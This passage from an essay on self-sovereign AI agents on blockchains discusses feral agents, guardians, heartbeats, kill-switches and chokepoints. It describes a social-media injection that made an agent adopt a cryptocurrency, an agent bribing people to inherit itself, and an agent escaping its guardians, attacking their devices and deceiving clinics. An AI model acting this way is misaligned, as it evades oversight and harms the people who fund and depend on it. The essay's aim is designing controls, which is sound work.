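One early example is Truth Terminal, a chatbot created by the artist Andy Ayrey. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) recounts that it obtained $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen, and that a cryptocurrency launched by its fans peaked at a value of $1 billion. Ayrey considered putting the chatbot's assets into a charitable trust, with trustees to guide it. This would have been a kind of guardianship added after launch, possible only because Ayrey was willing.

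Spore.fun, launched in 2024, runs agents in sealed hardware. The agents issue their own cryptocurrencies to pay for computing, and they create new agents. There were five generations by the time of Hu and Rong's later paper. But Qu and colleagues note that most such agents depend on selling novelty currencies, so a change in one platform's rules could ruin them.

In February 2026 a developer, Sigil Wen, claimed to have built the first AI that funds, improves and copies itself without human help. Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402 ?* reports that Vitalik Buterin objected, saying that putting more distance between humans and AI is bad for the world. He added that such projects rely on models run by highly centralised companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. If he is right, those companies could stop the projects.

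The evidence that agents can earn a living is weak, but it is also dated. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which a leading agent completed only 2.5% of freelance projects to a professional standard. Agents have improved quickly since then. Ball thinks the best current systems may already have all four properties on Qu and colleagues' list, though he cites no test of this. He also reports meeting people, some of them wealthy, who intend to release self-sovereign agents. That makes attempts likely, but it doesn't establish his conclusion that such agents are inevitable, because an agent released this way could still run out of money.

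### When the owner dies

An agent can also lose its owner without anyone planning it. The owner may die or lose the key, or the agent may belong to an online group whose members gradually leave. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, point out that blockchain records don't show whether an owner is dead or just inactive. An agent on a blockchain keeps trading until it runs out of money, and anyone who adds money to its wallet can revive it decades later. With nobody to notice or correct its mistakes, it may drift towards whatever covers its running costs. They call such agents "feral".

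Hu and Fangting explored what could be done by writing a fictional Ethereum standard dated 2035. It requires every agent to have a human owner and an heir. When a registry confirms the owner's death, the heir can claim the agent. If nobody does, a community vote chooses a new owner.

They then looked for ways to break it. A thief could bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead, and an heir to a valuable agent would have a reason to kill the owner. Stricter checks would bring back the notaries and courts that blockchains were meant to avoid, and an agent could still pay people to pose as its human owner and so inherit itself. The two developed this thought experiment in dialogue with language models, and it cannot show how likely any of these attacks is.

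A heartbeat avoids much of the problem because living people must keep renewing the agent's permission, so nobody has to prove that someone has died. If the fund's operator died, the guardians could keep renewing it while a court found a new operator. If the guardians disappeared too, payments would stop within a week. Nobody would inherit the agent's money, so nobody would gain from hastening a death, except perhaps the successor charity if the fund closed.

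Hu and Fangting acknowledge a more basic weakness in the fictional standard, which is that it binds only agents whose builders choose to adopt it. A heartbeat has the same limit, because it stops the fund's payments only through the enforcement point that checks it, and an agent with its own money could ignore it.

### Why build an agent that nobody can stop?

Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people who had deployed such agents and analysed ten public talks. The main attraction was that users don't have to trust a person. One developer said that buyers of an agent's currency feel safer when the agent holds the keys, because a human might suddenly sell everything and leave them with worthless coins. Another said that depositors need proof that nobody has installed a back door. A third developer valued that an agent can "keep executing the policy" after the people who wrote it have left.

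*The Agent Economy* (2026) makes a broader case for agents as economic peers of humans. It argues that people could not supervise each agent by hand if millions were at work.

The strongest case for the fund would involve a hostile government trying to close a clinic that treats its opponents. The government could threaten two guardians until they refused every grant to the clinic, but it could not threaten an agent that holds its own keys. Guardians give outsiders a way to restrain the agent, and some outsiders will have bad reasons to use it.

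Hu and colleagues argue that removing people from control protects users from dishonest people but forces them to trust a language model that can make things up or be tricked. Attackers flooded a Spore.fun agent's social media feed with claims about a cryptocurrency until the agent treated the cryptocurrency as its own. If sealed hardware prevents anyone from intervening when an agent like that controls real money, nobody can correct its mistakes.

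Hu and Rong distinguish two further problems: an accountability gap, where nobody can find a person to hold responsible, and an incapacitation gap, where punishing the responsible person doesn't stop the system. For example, the software behind Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from, kept running after a court sentenced one of the service's founders to more than five years in prison in 2024. A proposed type of company, owned by humans and operated by AIs, would give victims someone to sue but might not stop the agents.

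The law could unintentionally make this worse if keeping control of an agent brings liability, because cautious developers might then give up control. One developer told Hu and colleagues that his team was legally responsible for an agent because the team could keep it running or let it stop. Qu and colleagues suggest keeping some liability for anyone who materially enables or profits from such an agent, especially if they left out required safeguards.

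The interviewees mostly wanted assurance that no insider could steal the money or change the agent's policy. This doesn't require an unstoppable agent, because guardians who can only refuse or pause can't do either. But the interviewees also wanted resistance to censorship, and any power to stop the agent makes censorship easier. Choosing guardians in three countries would reduce this risk, though a government that controls the clinic's bank could still block the grant.

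### Building guardians in before launch

Guardians are easiest to put in place before the agent has any money. One interviewee wanted human "counselors" who could veto unusual or risky actions. Another described a group whose members could jointly approve an agent's upgrades or freeze it. *TRUST* (2026) proposes a network of auditors whose approval an agent must get before sensitive operations but not routine ones.

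Sealed hardware can help guardians by producing a signed proof of which program it is running. Before the donors handed over any money, the guardians could confirm that the agent's program stops when their permission lapses. The operator could not secretly remove this rule later. The proof does not show whether the language model will make good decisions. It is also little use if the agent may update its own program, so updates would need the guardians' approval too.

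Hu and Rong write that the people who deployed Spore.fun's agents can't terminate them. Yet a developer had earlier told Hu and colleagues that the team added a "kill-switch", which stops an agent if the value of its currency falls for two weeks. Both accounts could be true, because an automatic rule can stop an agent even when nobody can order it to stop. But this rule stops agents that are unpopular with investors, so it might not stop a harmful agent that is popular.

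It is safer for the account to check for the guardians' signatures than for the agent's program to do so, because a copy of the program without the check could spend the money. An agent can therefore hold its own key, sealed where nobody can reach it, and still be fully subject to guardians, as long as the account does not let that key alone move the money.

### What can outsiders cut off?

Once an agent has money it can spend alone, guardians have to rely on other organisations. Issuers of some digital currencies can freeze an agent's funds, and websites and data suppliers can refuse to serve it. In the interviews, one developer said that most agents "collapse when you cut off data feeds or API access" (an API lets software use an outside service). Buterin's proposal for weekly chip signatures would add a much blunter control over computing.

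Hu and Rong cite research showing that US sanctions on Tornado Cash left its software intact but sharply reduced its use, because companies complied with them. An AI agent might be easier to stop this way than Tornado Cash, because it has to keep buying computing power. Ball notes that this expense is the main natural limit on how far agents can spread.

Chokepoints with gaps can still work by raising an agent's costs. Suppose nine out of ten hosting companies refuse to serve unidentified agents, and the tenth charges $3 an hour instead of $1. The blogging agent's weekly bill would rise from $168 to $504, far above its $200 income. An agent with stolen money could keep paying longer, so freezing its assets early would matter more.

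Agents can move to wherever the rules are weakest, much as Bitcoin mining moved after China banned it in 2021. Hu and Rong still think it is easier to regulate the relatively few organisations that make sealed chips or maintain blockchains than to find anonymous agents. But those organisations would then hold great power over everyone who uses their products, often with less public accountability than a regulator. Hu and Rong want people to be able to understand, challenge and change the rules these organisations impose.

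The fund's guardians have no authority over a chipmaker or a currency issuer, but before launch the operator could sign contracts requiring the fund's hosting company and model supplier to suspend the agent when two guardians send a signed order. Suspension would stop the agent's emails as well as its payments, but it would not stop a copy that had already moved elsewhere.

### Could guardianship be worth the agent's while?

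Ball argues against banning all self-sovereign agents, because a ban would shut law-abiding ones out of honest work and push them towards crime. He proposes giving each agent a lasting identifier. Agents that broke the law would go on a blacklist and lose access to their assets, while others could trade freely. He would still restrict which physical things agents could buy or operate, such as houses and bulldozers.

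Guardians could be part of such a bargain if customers and insurers preferred agents that had them. Suppose an agent earns $2,000 a month from customers who insist on guardians, and could earn only $900 a month from those who don't. Abandoning its guardians would cost it $1,100 a month, or $66,000 over five years. It would have no financial reason to do that to steal $50,000, but it would have one if it could steal $100,000. Guardians would need to keep the amount it could steal below the amount it would lose by abandoning them.

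The bargain also depends on the agent being unable to start again under a new name. If it could build a fresh reputation in six months, leaving would cost it only $6,600. The bargain might not deter an agent that expected to be shut down soon or cared about something other than money.

The necessary identity system doesn't exist. a16z crypto's *Agents are starting to operate real systems*, written by an investor in this industry, says that agents have no widely accepted way to prove whom they represent or what they may do, and predicts that merchants will keep blocking them until such a method exists. According to Ruan, the US standards agency NIST has begun work on agent identity. Two draft Ethereum standards also cover parts of the problem. Hu and Rong explain that ERC-8004 would record agents' identities and reputations, while ERC-8183 would hold back payment for a job until an evaluator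 approved the work. Both would affect only agents that chose to use them, so they would work best if well-paid jobs required them.

### What survives if the agent refuses to cooperate?

A corrigible agent, one that accepts correction, would not try to escape its guardians. An agent that does try is a harder case, and the next table compares two versions of it. In the first, the agent escapes but the fund's money stays behind the enforcement point. In the second, the agent can spend the money using its own key alone.

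| Guarantee | Money behind the enforcement point | Money under the agent's own key |
|---|---|---|
| Large payments need two guardians | Survives | Lost |
| A pause stops payments from the fund | Survives | Lost |
| A weekly cap limits losses | Survives | Lost, unless the account itself applies the cap |
| A pause stops the agent's other activities | Survives only where suppliers obey it | Survives only where suppliers obey it |
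| The agent keeps to its core rules | Lost | Lost |
| Somebody answers for the harm | The operator, if a court can reach it | Possibly nobody |

The guarantees in the first column cover only the fund's money. An escaped copy of the agent could still deceive clinics, earn money elsewhere or hire people, and the guardians could do little about it. It could also attack the guardians' devices or the enforcement point. The agents that broke into Hugging Face show that this threat is realistic, so the enforcement point should run on computers that the agent can reach only to submit requests.

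If that separation holds, even a hostile agent can take only a limited amount from the fund. The agent could send itself small payments until a guardian noticed and paused it. If it also blocked the guardians' messages, their last permission would expire within a week. With payments capped at $100,000 in any seven days, the other $900,000 would still be in the account.
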